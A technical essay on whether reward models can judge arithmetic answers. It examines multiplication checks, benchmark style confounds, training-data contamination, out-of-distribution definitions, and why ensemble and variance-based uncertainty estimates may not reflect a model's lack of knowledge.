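A model that can compute an answer may not use this ability when it judges one. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small language models short word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem came with a solution, and the model had to say whether the solution was valid. All four models could compute the sums with 100% accuracy.

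The researchers first put an error in only one of two places. A solution might contain 5 + 8 = 16 but end with Jane having 13 apples, or contain 5 + 8 = 13 but end with her having 16. The models had to mark the faulty version invalid and a correct version valid. They did both in about 60% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then put the same error in both places, so that 5 + 8 = 16 and Jane has 16 apples. All four models struggled, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged both versions correctly in only 12% of pairs.

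Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this failure to a small set of components that compare the digits in the two places. If the digits match, the model tends to accept the solution. The comparison happens in the middle layers, so it can't use the correct sum, which appears only in later layers. When the researchers copied the internal state from layer 22 back into layer 1, accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

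The experiment tested language models that answered in words, on sums much simpler than long multiplication. A reward model's value head reads the last layer, where the result of a calculation could be available, and reward-model training can change how the earlier layers use that result. So the experiment doesn't prove that a reward model would fail in the same way, but it does show that a network can do arithmetic and still fail to detect arithmetic errors. A bare product is also particularly hard to check for a model that relies on matching digits, because the response doesn't state the result a second time for comparison.

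A generative reward model can avoid some of these limits by writing out its judgement. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) describes one built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same size and family as URM's underlying model. Its developers trained it first on correct solutions to mathematical problems, then to write evaluations of given solutions. Such a model could work through 713 × 4104 column by column before judging an answer, or use a calculator if it had access to one. Its written checks could still contain slips like the one in 62 × 79, but multiplication would be a much weaker example of something it can't judge.

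### Three wrong answers to one problem

A reward model can reject a wrong product for several reasons, some of which require almost no arithmetic. The correct answer to 713 × 4104 is 2926152, and the following wrong answers distinguish between those reasons.

| Wrong answer | Change | Size of error | Simple check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3926152 | First digit | 34% | 700 × 4,100 is about 2.9 million |
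| 2926153 | Last digit | 0.00003% | 3 × 4 ends in 2 |
| 2962152 | Third and fourth digits swapped | 1.2% | None of the usual ones |

A reward model could score 3926152 below the correct answer using only a rough estimate of size, such as the rounding that Gambardella and colleagues suspect. The second wrong answer is almost exactly the right size, so rejecting it suggests that the model checked the last digit against the times table or learned a rule with the same effect. A model could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. In Gambardella and colleagues' experiments, language models were much better at first digits than at last ones.

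The third answer, 2962152, has the right number of digits, and its last three digits are correct. Swapping two digits leaves the digit sum at 27, so the answer also passes the check of comparing digit sums. Rounding to 700 × 4,100 gives 2,870,000, which is 2% below the correct answer and 3% below the wrong one, so a rough estimate can hardly separate them. To reject this answer for a good reason, a reward model needs accurate information about the middle columns, where ordinary training failed in the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

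Even this would not prove that the model had carried out long multiplication. It could reject the wrong answer using a closer estimate, 713 × 4,100 = 2,923,300, which is within 0.1% of the correct answer but 1.3% away from the wrong one. Comparing remainders after division by 11 would also expose the swap. Both methods still involve calculating with the numbers in the prompt, so a model that used them could work out considerably more about the product than its size and last digit. Luck is a more serious problem. A reward model has to score each answer, and one that had no information about the product would rank the correct answer above any particular wrong one half the time. Only a consistent preference for the correct answer across many products would be informative.

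The third kind of error is also closest to the ones that language models make. In the experiment by Bolton and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's wrong answers differed from the correct product by an average of 1.1%. The two mistakes in *Large Language Models* were of the same kind. The model gave 299 × 89 as 26911 instead of 26611, and 378 × 64 as 24072 instead of 24192. Both answers have the right length and last digit and are within about 1% of the correct product. A digit-sum check would have caught these two mistakes, but it would miss the swap.

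Bolton and colleagues also found that when the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 wrote a wrong tens digit, that digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. They suggest that the network represents a digit's parity more robustly than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from Llama and Gemma. Parity would not help a reward model with the same weakness to check 2962152, because the swapped digits, 2 and 6, are both even.

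### Do reward models notice wrong mathematics?

Most of the evidence comes from worked solutions to mathematical problems, and the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the incorrect ones. The task looks easy on RewardBench, where URM scored 97.0 in the reasoning category, which has 447 mathematical problems and 984 coding tasks. According to *AceMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, reward models had passed 95% on the mathematical problems.

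The style of the solutions may account for some of this success. For each mathematical problem in RewardBench, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect one. Human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed, so a reward model could often choose correctly by recognising who wrote each solution, without finding the error.

RewardMATH removes much of that clue. It uses 500 problems from the same source, and GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution in its own style. The reward model has to rank this solution above nine incorrect ones. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) explains that the incorrect solutions come from 14 language models. *AceMath* reports that most reward models scored around 30% or lower on this test. Random choice would give 10%.

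These percentages are not directly comparable, because picking the correct solution out of ten is harder than picking it out of two. For a rough comparison, suppose the scores of correct and incorrect solutions follow two bell curves of equal width. A reward model that gets 95% of one-to-one comparisons right would then pick the correct solution out of ten about 77% of the time. One that picks the correct solution out of ten only 30% of the time would get about 73% of one-to-one comparisons right. So the larger number of candidates explains only part of the fall, and the rest presumably comes from the change in the solutions themselves. This also suggests that these reward models could detect some errors, since 73% is well above chance.

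*RM-Bench* controls style more directly. Each of its 529 mathematical items has a correct and an incorrect solution, both sampled from GPT-4o and classified by comparison with the known answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o produce three versions of every solution: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. In easy pairs the correct solution has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the incorrect solution has the more elaborate style. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out, a reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

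The benchmark also covers general conversation, code and safety. Across all four subjects, URM's base model averaged 70.1%, one of the best results among nearly 40 reward models. On hard pairs, the best models scored 46.6%, worse than guessing. Mathematics and code were the most difficult subjects. Reward models could therefore score well on RewardBench while depending strongly on style.

Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of URM built on Llama 3. They gave it three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The correct one scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66. This is a single example, which the researchers chose to make a point. But the change resembles altering one digit of a product,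 which also makes the answer wrong while leaving almost all of the text the same.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained specifically to judge mathematical correctness. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, then altered the question or the solution and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the question had little effect, replacing it with another question had a moderate effect, and putting random numbers in the original question changed the scores most, especially on school-level word problems.

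They also used the altered inputs for best-of-n selection. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from four mathematical benchmarks, and a reward model chose among eight answers.

| What the reward model read | Average accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| No reward model, single answer | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% |
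| Solution with a different question | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent without really understanding the problem. The table supports part of this, since the reward model kept about 70% of its benefit when the question was deleted. However, a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so deleting the question may remove very little information. And when the numbers in the question change, the old solution is wrong, so a good checker's score should change a lot. The researchers measured only the size of the change, so their results don't show whether the scores fell, as they should have.

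Unlike these solutions, a bare product doesn't repeat the numbers in the question, so a reward model can't judge 2926152 without reading the prompt. It also contains no working whose coherence the model could assess. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by deleting every step of a solution and leaving only the final answer. This changed the scores more than any of their other deletions.

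## Is a random multiplication problem really out of distribution?

The exact text of a multiplication problem with random numbers may be new to a reward model, but any language model trained on a large sample of the web has been trained on multiplication. Lou and colleagues chose such problems because they are difficult and use random numbers, but neither property shows that this kind of task is unfamiliar.

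### New text, new task or hard task?

A prompt has string novelty if its exact text does not appear in the training data. It has task novelty if the data contain few or no examples of the kind of work it asks for. It is difficult if the model does that work badly, for whatever reason. Four short requests show that these properties can occur separately.

| Request | New text? | New task? | Hard for a language model? |
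|---|---|---|---|
| Copy out the number 58209317446 | Almost certainly | No | No |
| Will share prices rise next week? | No | No | Yes |
| If a ◊ b means the first digit of a followed by the last digit of b, what is 47 ◊ 82? | Probably | The operation is new | No |
| 21343 × 39414 = ? (no working allowed) | Probably | No | Yes |

A model can copy a number it has never seen, because copying works the same way for every number. People often ask about next week's share prices, but more examples of the question would not make a model's answers reliable. A model can get the answer to the made-up operation, 42, by applying the definition in the prompt.

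Bai and colleagues trained small networks only on four-digit multiplication problems and their answers, and the task stayed hard even though it was familiar. More data should be able to reduce epistemic uncertainty, but if a network doesn't learn the method through ordinary training, many more problems and answers may not help. High uncertainty would then be a sensible response to a hard task, but it wouldn't mean that the training data lacked examples.

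Whether a task is new to a reward model also depends on how broadly one defines the task. Scoring an answer to 713 × 4104 could count as arithmetic, as multiplication, as multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one, or as judging a bare number as a reply to a user. The model's training data may include a lot of arithmetic but almost no replies that are just a number.

### How likely is it that the exact problem has appeared before?

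Suppose a corpus contains N multiplication problems of one size, each drawn independently and with equal probability from M possible problems. Each draw misses a particular problem with probability 1 − 1/M, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/M)^N. For large M this is very close to e^(−N/M), which gives

P(the problem appears at least once) ≈ 1 − e^(−N/M).

With N set at 10 million, the result depends heavily on the length of the numbers.

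| Size of the two numbers | Possible problems (M) | Chance that a given problem appears |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits × two digits | 8,100 | Practically 100% |
| Three × three | 810,000 | Over 99.99% |
| Three × four | 8.1 million | 71% |
| Four × four | 81 million | 12% |
| Five × five | 8.1 billion | 0.12% |

Two of the three items that Lou and colleagues print are three-digit by four-digit problems. If a corpus contains 10 million problems of that size, the chance that at least one of the two appears is 1 − 0.29², or about 92%. The five-digit item is much less likely to appear, since a corpus would need about 5.6 billion problems of that size to have an even chance of containing it.

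The figure of 10 million is only an illustration, since Meta has not published the training text of Llama 3.1, the language model inside URM. A single synthetic file could supply that many problems, since a short program could write them in minutes. Text written by people is less likely to contain so many, and its numbers are far from uniform. People multiply prices, hours and round quantities, so 250 × 4000 probably occurs much more often than 713 × 4104. Repeats of popular problems add no new ones, so a randomly chosen test problem is less likely to appear in an uneven corpus than in an even one of the same size.

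The answer also depends on whether the examples are independent, because dependent examples can cover fewer or more problems than independent ones. Copies of the same web page add to N without covering more problems, while a program that listed every three-digit by four-digit product in order would cover all of them in 8.1 million lines.

The formula also doesn't account for notation. Lou and colleagues wrote "713 * 4104 =?", but a corpus might contain the same problem with a different multiplication sign, in words, or with the numbers swapped, so the exact string is rarer than the problem. Counting the swapped order as a match roughly doubles the chance for the five-digit item, to 0.25%.

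The later stages of training use much less data. Liu and colleagues, who built URM's base model, used 81,973 preference pairs. Even if every pair had been about a three-digit by four-digit product, the chance of any given product appearing would be only 1%. A problem with random numbers is therefore almost certainly new text relative to the preference data. Lou and colleagues, however, applied the argument to the language model's whole training text, where it is reliable only for the longest of their three items.

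### Random arithmetic as protection against leaked answers

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning also generate random arithmetic, often to avoid contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or their answers. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected contamination because other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematical benchmarks even when trained with random rewards.

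To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a recent version of LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly. Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but none of the 30 from 2025.

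These results make it very likely that Qwen2.5 had trained on the older problems. Llama's low figures are weaker evidence that it had not, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. When the prompt included 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama's rate of exact completion rose to 17.8%. Some of those completions must have been guesses from context, since Llama also completed 5% of the LiveMathBench problems.

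Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with random numbers and operations. One five-step example is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals about 8586.0004. They created every expression after the public release of Qwen2.5, so the developers could not have copied the items from this dataset. A chance match is also extremely unlikely. Apart from its exponents, the example contains nine whole numbers below 100. If each could be anything from 1 to 99, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁷ expressions of that shape alone. A corpus with 10 trillion random ones would contain a given expression with a probability of about 0.001%. Chaining several small numbers therefore gives much stronger string novelty than multiplying two five-digit ones.

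Qwen2.5's accuracy on these problems fell steadily as the number of steps rose, as we would expect if the model were calculating answers rather than recalling them. Training with correct rewards consistently improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues describe this as an out-of-distribution evaluation, but their argument requires only that the problem strings be new. They wanted problems that a model could not have memorised but could solve with methods it already had, so a completely unfamiliar task would have been a poor choice. Lou and colleagues use the same kind of generator but need more than new strings, because they interpret high uncertainty on the items as a lack of relevant knowledge.

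### New problems can call for familiar methods

Using new numbers in a problem does not make the procedure for solving it new. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Probe with Participation Trophies* about their own experiment, in which they generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for evaluation. They add that generating problems from templates does not guarantee that those problems are absent from a large corpus.

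Their main subject was OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout its training. Pre-training was followed by mid-training, a shorter phase on a more selective mixture of text that included the GSM8K training problems and similar material from the TinyGSM-MIND collection. OLMo-2 is therefore a documented case of a model whose general training contained problems very similar to the generated ones. But these are word problems, so they don't give a count of bare products to use in the coverage formula.

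Mao and colleagues further trained different checkpoints on the same generated problems, rewarding either correct answers or answers chosen by a coin toss. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither kind of reward raised accuracy by more than about half a percentage point on average. At the end of pre-training, the model solved 2.5% of the evaluation problems. Rewarding correct answers raised this by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. At 5 billion tokens into mid-training, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points, with four of eight runs ending between 59% and 77.5%.

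The test problems were the same throughout, so their text can't explain the change, but the checkpoints had learned different things beforehand. It is less certain that the GSM8K-style material was responsible, because mid-training also changed the rest of the mixture and the learning rate. The effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve mid-training checkpoints, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

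Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy but responded very differently to correct rewards. The best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best from the other reached 55%. A low score is therefore a poor measure of how much relevant knowledge a model has. A model that scores low on multiplication could have learned almost nothing about it, or could need only a little further training to do it well.

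Their results partly disagree with those of Wu and colleagues, who attributed the benefit of random rewards to leaked answers. OLMo-2 improved on newly generated problems, so recall of particular answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two teams used different models and kinds of arithmetic, so both results could hold in their own settings.

In a further experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematical problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best run with random rewards. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. A prompt can therefore elicit a familiar way of working even if its question appears in no corpus, because the words around the question are familiar.

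### Outside which data?

URM was trained on several datasets in turn, and whether multiplication is out of distribution depends on which one is considered. Its language model was certainly trained on arithmetic in pre-training, from textbooks, web pages and program code. Developers say even less about the data used after pre-training than about the pre-training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that the developers of Llama 3 reported 10 million samples for instruction training and preference modelling, without further detail.

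At least 36% of the preference pairs used to train URM's base model are mathematical. To strengthen mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues took the top 30% of the pairs in those two subjects from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets, and the top 10% in other subjects. Of the 59,539 pairs they took from Magpie, 29,657 were mathematical. The full collection has 81,973 pairs, and the mathematical share is higher than 36% if the other sources also contain mathematics.

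Magpie's questions also came from Llama models. Its creators gave a model only the opening of a user's turn, and the model wrote the question. About 99,000 of some 343,000 Magpie pairs (29%) were mathematical, an estimate worked out from the selection rates. That share partly reflects categories the creators set in advance, but questions that Llama models write are unlikely to be out of distribution for a reward model built from Llama.

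However, few of these pairs can have looked like the multiplication items. Responses in the two largest Magpie sets average 584 and 670 tokens, long enough for a full worked solution, while a seven- or nine-digit product is only about three Llama 3 tokens long. The multiplication items thus shared a subject with the preference data but had a very different form. Lou and colleagues don't say which of their two base models they used for the multiplication test, so this history may not apply to it.

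The last dataset is HelpSteer 2, which has 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their conversations with ChatGPT. Wang, Dong and colleagues removed prompts that contained code because their annotators lacked the expertise to judge it. They sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, but did not set out to cover reasoning.

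The earlier dataset *HelpSteer* (2023) was even further from mathematics. Its prompts covered eight kinds of task, including summarising, rewriting, brainstorming and answering questions from a supplied text, and none was mathematical.

Nevertheless, the amount of mathematics in the ratings is a poor guide to how well a reward model will judge mathematics. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each dataset and tested the results on RewardBench. In the reasoning category, the HelpSteer model scored 54.9% and the HelpSteer 2 model scored 90.7%, although neither dataset focused on reasoning. The high score surprised them, and they suggest that learning to recognise factually correct answers may have carried over to reasoning. Style probably helped too, because correct and incorrect solutions in that benchmark differ in style. But the better model must have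 got much of the knowledge it used from its earlier training, and learned from the ratings which of that knowledge to apply.

The multiplication items are most plausibly out of distribution relative to HelpSteer 2. Its rated responses average about 1,500 characters, while the three products have between seven and nine. But any bare number, including the answer to 2 + 2, would have the same unusual form, so the test didn't need random numbers or hard multiplication to produce it.

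### Near and far shifts

Researchers often distinguish between near and far out-of-distribution data. Near data differ from the training data in a few respects, such as the source of the questions, while far data differ in subject, form or both. In *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction within mathematics. They trained language models on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. They used five other sets of word problems, including GSM8K, as near data, and problems in algebra, geometry, probability, number theory and precalculus as far data.

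They compared ways of detecting the unfamiliar problems. Their main measure is the probability that a method gives a random out-of-distribution example a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is chance. The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were:

| Basis of the score | Far data | Near data |
|---|---|---|
| How improbable the model finds its own answer | 85.6% | 59.4% |
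| Distance of the question's internal representation from the training questions | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Distance of the answer's internal representation from the training answers | 74.9% | 44.5% |
| Changes in the representation from layer to layer | 98.8% | 92.6% |

The first three methods detected far data fairly well but did little better than chance, or worse, on near data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose the fourth method, which measures at each layer how far the model's representation of the answer lies from those of the training examples, then averages how much that distance changes between layers. The gap between near and far data was much smaller in GPT2-XL, an older and smaller model, so the gap depends on the model as well as the data.

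On this scale, a bare multiplication problem is far from the conversations in HelpSteer 2 and nearer to the mathematical pairs used to train URM's base model. A detector that separates such problems from the conversations has therefore passed an easy version of the task, the kind that even the weaker methods in the table could often handle.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues faced the same obstacle as Lou and colleagues, because Llama 2's training data are not public. They adopted a rule from earlier work that counts a dataset as out of distribution if it exceeds the base model's capabilities. This rule conflates difficulty with novelty. If two networks of different sizes trained on the same text and only the larger one learned to solve a kind of problem, the rule would make that problem out of distribution for the smaller network alone. It would also classify four-digit multiplication as out of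 distribution for networks that Bai and colleagues had trained only on such problems.

The rule also makes their results harder to interpret. Algebra and geometry problems are both harder than MultiArith problems and less like them, so a score that rises on them could reflect either difference. SingleOp, one of the near datasets, provides a partial check. Its problems need only one operation, so they should be no harder than MultiArith's, but the layer-based method still flagged about 96% of them. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the method's success.

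### Why answers made of digits are hard to tell apart

Mathematical answers use very few different tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found only 14 distinct tokens among the 16,136 in the answers to a set of easy arithmetic problems. A sample of 10,000 tokens from translations contained 2,980 distinct tokens. Very different questions can also have the same answer, as 1 + 3 and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4.

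As a result, the answers to unrelated problems have similar internal representations, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues call "pattern collapse". This effect explains why distance between answers was such a poor signal in their experiments. If algebra and arithmetic answers both end in a short string of digits, an answer from one can lie very close to answers from the other.

Questions have a related problem, because representations of text tend to reflect shared symbols more than shared mathematics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared 2 + 3 + 4 with three other expressions, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The expression 8 − 0 + 9 scored lowest, at 0.65, although it requires almost the same skill. A long sum of three-digit products scored 0.78, and a product of powers of x and y scored 0.83.

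The narrowing may be milder in URM, because these experiments used language models that wrote answers, whereas a reward model takes the question and answer together as input. Llama 3 also has 1,110 different number tokens, each up to three digits long, where Llama 2 has ten. But a score based on token patterns would still separate a product from a paragraph of advice easily, and one product from another only with difficulty. The correct answer 2926152 and the incorrect 2926153 would score as almost equally unfamiliar because they differ in a single digit.

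## What does higher uncertainty on these prompts show?

Lou and colleagues think uncertainty rose on the arithmetic prompts because the models lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. Their paper's subtitle describes the method as teaching reward models to "know what is unknown". Lack of knowledge is one possible cause, but several others would have produced the same rise, including some unrelated to whether a model can check a multiplication.

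### What else differed between the two groups?

The two groups of examples differed in at least five ways, so the rise in uncertainty is weaker evidence that uncertainty tracks knowledge than it would be if they had differed only in whether URM could judge them.

| Feature | HelpSteer 2 examples | Multiplication items | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Sentences, mostly in long conversations | Digits and symbols | Few or no ratings constrained the value head on text like the arithmetic |
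| Response length | 12 to 61 words | Seven to nine digits | The value head may respond to length alone |
| Role in training | Part of URM's training data | New | Training pulled all three members towards the same ratings on the conversations |
| Selection | Chosen for "consistent scores" | Generated at random | The conversations should have narrow distributions |
| Difficulty | Everyday advice and explanation | Hard to check in one pass | URM may lack the knowledge to judge the arithmetic |

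Only the last row matches the explanation that Lou and colleagues prefer. The effects in the training and selection rows would make uncertainty on the conversations unusually low, so the contrast would look large even if uncertainty on the arithmetic was no higher than on an ordinary new conversation. Selection probably matters more than prior training, because a single pass through the ratings gives the model little chance to memorise them.

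A wide distribution could even be an accurate forecast. Some people would find a bare number a helpful reply to a multiplication problem, and others would want to see the working. If annotators would disagree in this way, URM should predict a wide spread of ratings, however well it can multiply. Lou and colleagues designed the predicted variance to measure this kind of disagreement, but they interpret its rise on arithmetic as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

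### How much can six items show?

A permutation test measures how often randomly dividing the same items into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Six items can be divided into an arithmetic group of three and a conversation group of three in 20 ways. Only one of these puts the three highest uncertainties in the arithmetic group. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, even if all three multiplication items had higher uncertainty than all three conversations.

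Lou and colleagues print three items per group and do not state a larger number. If they used only those, their data could at best just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Five items per group would have allowed a p-value as low as 1/252, and ten per group 1/184,756. Adding more items would have taken almost no effort. The three ensemble members and two measures of uncertainty do not enlarge the sample, because they all apply to the same six items.

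A small p-value would not remove the confounds. With a thousand items per group, we could be certain that the groups differ, but we would know no more about why.

### Why the predicted variance can rise

On text unlike HelpSteer 2, the predicted variance is an extrapolation. It could have gone up or down, so the rise needs an explanation.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without using the input. Under a Gaussian likelihood loss, like the one used for URM, that guess is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of all the training labels. This drift could explain higher uncertainty without assuming that the network recognises its own ignorance.

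The overall distribution of labels is wider than the network's usual predictions because its variance equals the average variance within each kind of input plus the variance between the kinds' averages. Suppose half the responses in a training set get ratings scattered around 2 and the other half get ratings scattered around 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that can tell the two kinds apart will predict a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that ignores the input does best by predicting a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, or a standard deviation of about 1.12. Its predicted distribution is more than twice as wide, whether the input is a multiplication problem, a Finnish poem or a string of random symbols.

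Kang, Setlur and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced internal representations that overlapped less with the directions the layers' weights respond to. The signal from the input therefore shrank from layer to layer, and terms that don't depend on the input increasingly determined the output. They observed this pattern across eight datasets and three loss functions. When they rotated handwritten digits or added noise to photographs, networks trained with the Gaussian loss predicted higher variance as the distortion increased.

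It is uncertain how far this applies to URM. Only one of the datasets was text, and the researchers also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (designed to fool a network). Llama models rescale the final hidden state to a standard size, so it can't shrink, but an unfamiliar state could still line up poorly with the value head's weights. Lou and colleagues could check whether URM reverts to a constant. If it does, the three multiplication items should have nearly the same means and variances as one another, and those means should be close to the average rating in HelpSteer 2.

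*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) identifies another source of high variance, which can arise during training. Under the Gaussian loss, the gradient for the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance, so the same error produces a quarter of the gradient when the predicted standard deviation is 2 instead of 1. If a network fits some region badly at first, it assigns a high variance there, which slows any improvement in the fit. In one example, a network trained this way failed to fit a simple sine wave, although training with squared error succeeded.

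URM's variance may therefore combine disagreement among annotators with URM's own failure to predict their ratings. This partly supports Lou and colleagues' interpretation, because a failure to predict ratings is closer to a lack of knowledge than annotator disagreement is. If HelpSteer 2 contained numerical answers whose correctness ratings URM could not predict, URM could have learned to give such answers wide distributions. But then the high variance would come from familiar examples of a hard task, so it would not be good evidence that an input was out of distribution.

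### A reward model can be wrong and steady

A drift towards a default output doesn't always raise uncertainty. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large body of text is trained further on a smaller dataset. They argue that the default comes from the fine-tuning examples that require knowledge the original model lacks. The model can't learn the right answer to each of these examples separately, but it can reduce its loss by learning what their answers are usually like. It later gives the same kind of answer to other unfamiliar questions.

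They tested this on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how well the original model answered it after seeing a few examples. They then fine-tuned reward models to give correct answers a reward of 1 and incorrect answers 0. Half of the training answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version of the training set and all incorrect in the other.

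Both reward models separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's rewards drifted towards 1 for every answer and the second's towards 0, so each would be confidently wrong on some answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers did not train ensembles, but reward models fine-tuned on the same examples should learn the same default reward. Their scores would then agree, so a developer who relied on ensemble disagreement would receive no warning.

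When a policy learns from a reward model's scores, it matters whether the model defaults to high or low scores on unfamiliar inputs. In a further experiment, Llama 2 wrote biographies and plot summaries. Two reward models were trained on labels from an automated fact-checker, which added 2 points for each true statement and deducted 3 for each false one. The first reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5, which could contain many true statements that Llama 2 had no knowledge of, and it greatly overestimated the scores on unfamiliar subjects. The second learned from Llama 2's own texts, where unfamiliar subjects usually came with errors and low scores, and it did not overestimate. After reinforcement learning with the first reward model, 53% of the statements in the policy's biographies were true, compared with 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 54% and 80%.

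In these experiments, Kang, Wallace and colleagues kept the style of the questions the same and varied whether the original model had the relevant knowledge. The multiplication test instead presents a familiar subject in an unfamiliar form. A policy under training is likely to produce many answers with a familiar form but unfamiliar content, such as a fluent biography of an obscure person. Higher variance on bare products gives little evidence about whether URM would flag such answers.

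### What do ensemble members disagree about?

Reversion to a constant can explain the rise in variance but not the rise in URME's reward gap. All three members learned from the same ratings, so the best constant guess is the same for each. If all three reverted to it completely, their rewards would move closer together.

The members share a base model, but their value heads started from different random values, which can produce a gap, as a simplified case shows. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, one large for prose and one large for bare digits, and the value head outputs their weighted sum. Every training response is prose, with the hidden state (1, 0). Training then brings the first weight to the same value in all members but leaves each member's second weight at its random starting value.

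| Member | First weight | Second weight | Reward for prose (1, 0) | Reward for a bare number (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B | 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −1.0 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 |

The reward gap is zero for prose and 2.2 for the bare number. The gap shows that no training example constrained the second weight, but it doesn't depend on whether the number is the right answer or whether the network could determine that.

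The real URME is more complicated because Lou and colleagues trained the whole network as well as the head. Still, their settings suggest that much of the initial randomness remained after training. They used a learning rate of 0.000002 and made one pass through about 21,000 responses in batches of 64, or roughly 330 steps. If they used Adam, the usual optimiser, each step would change a weight by about the learning rate at most, so no weight would move by much more than 0.0007. Standard random starting values for a head of this size are around 0.01. The head can still fit the ratings because many tiny changes add up, but its weights would stay close to their random starting values.

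The shared base also limits disagreement. According to *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022), fine-tuning the same model several times usually leaves the parameters close to where they started and produces models too similar for combining them to help much. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) raises the same concern about highly correlated predictions and tests random heads, data order and random subsets of the data as separate ways to create variety. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an extreme case, an ensemble of ten reward models that share one frozen language model and differ only in their heads, which have 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

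In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how well disagreement predicts error in such ensembles. They first trained one reward model on all the available human comparisons of summaries and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on a subset of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, so that they knew the exact error of each prediction. The members shared a base model but had different random heads and different random halves of the data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, where 1 is perfect agreement, was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36, even with 42. Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation was weak because the members shared a base model.

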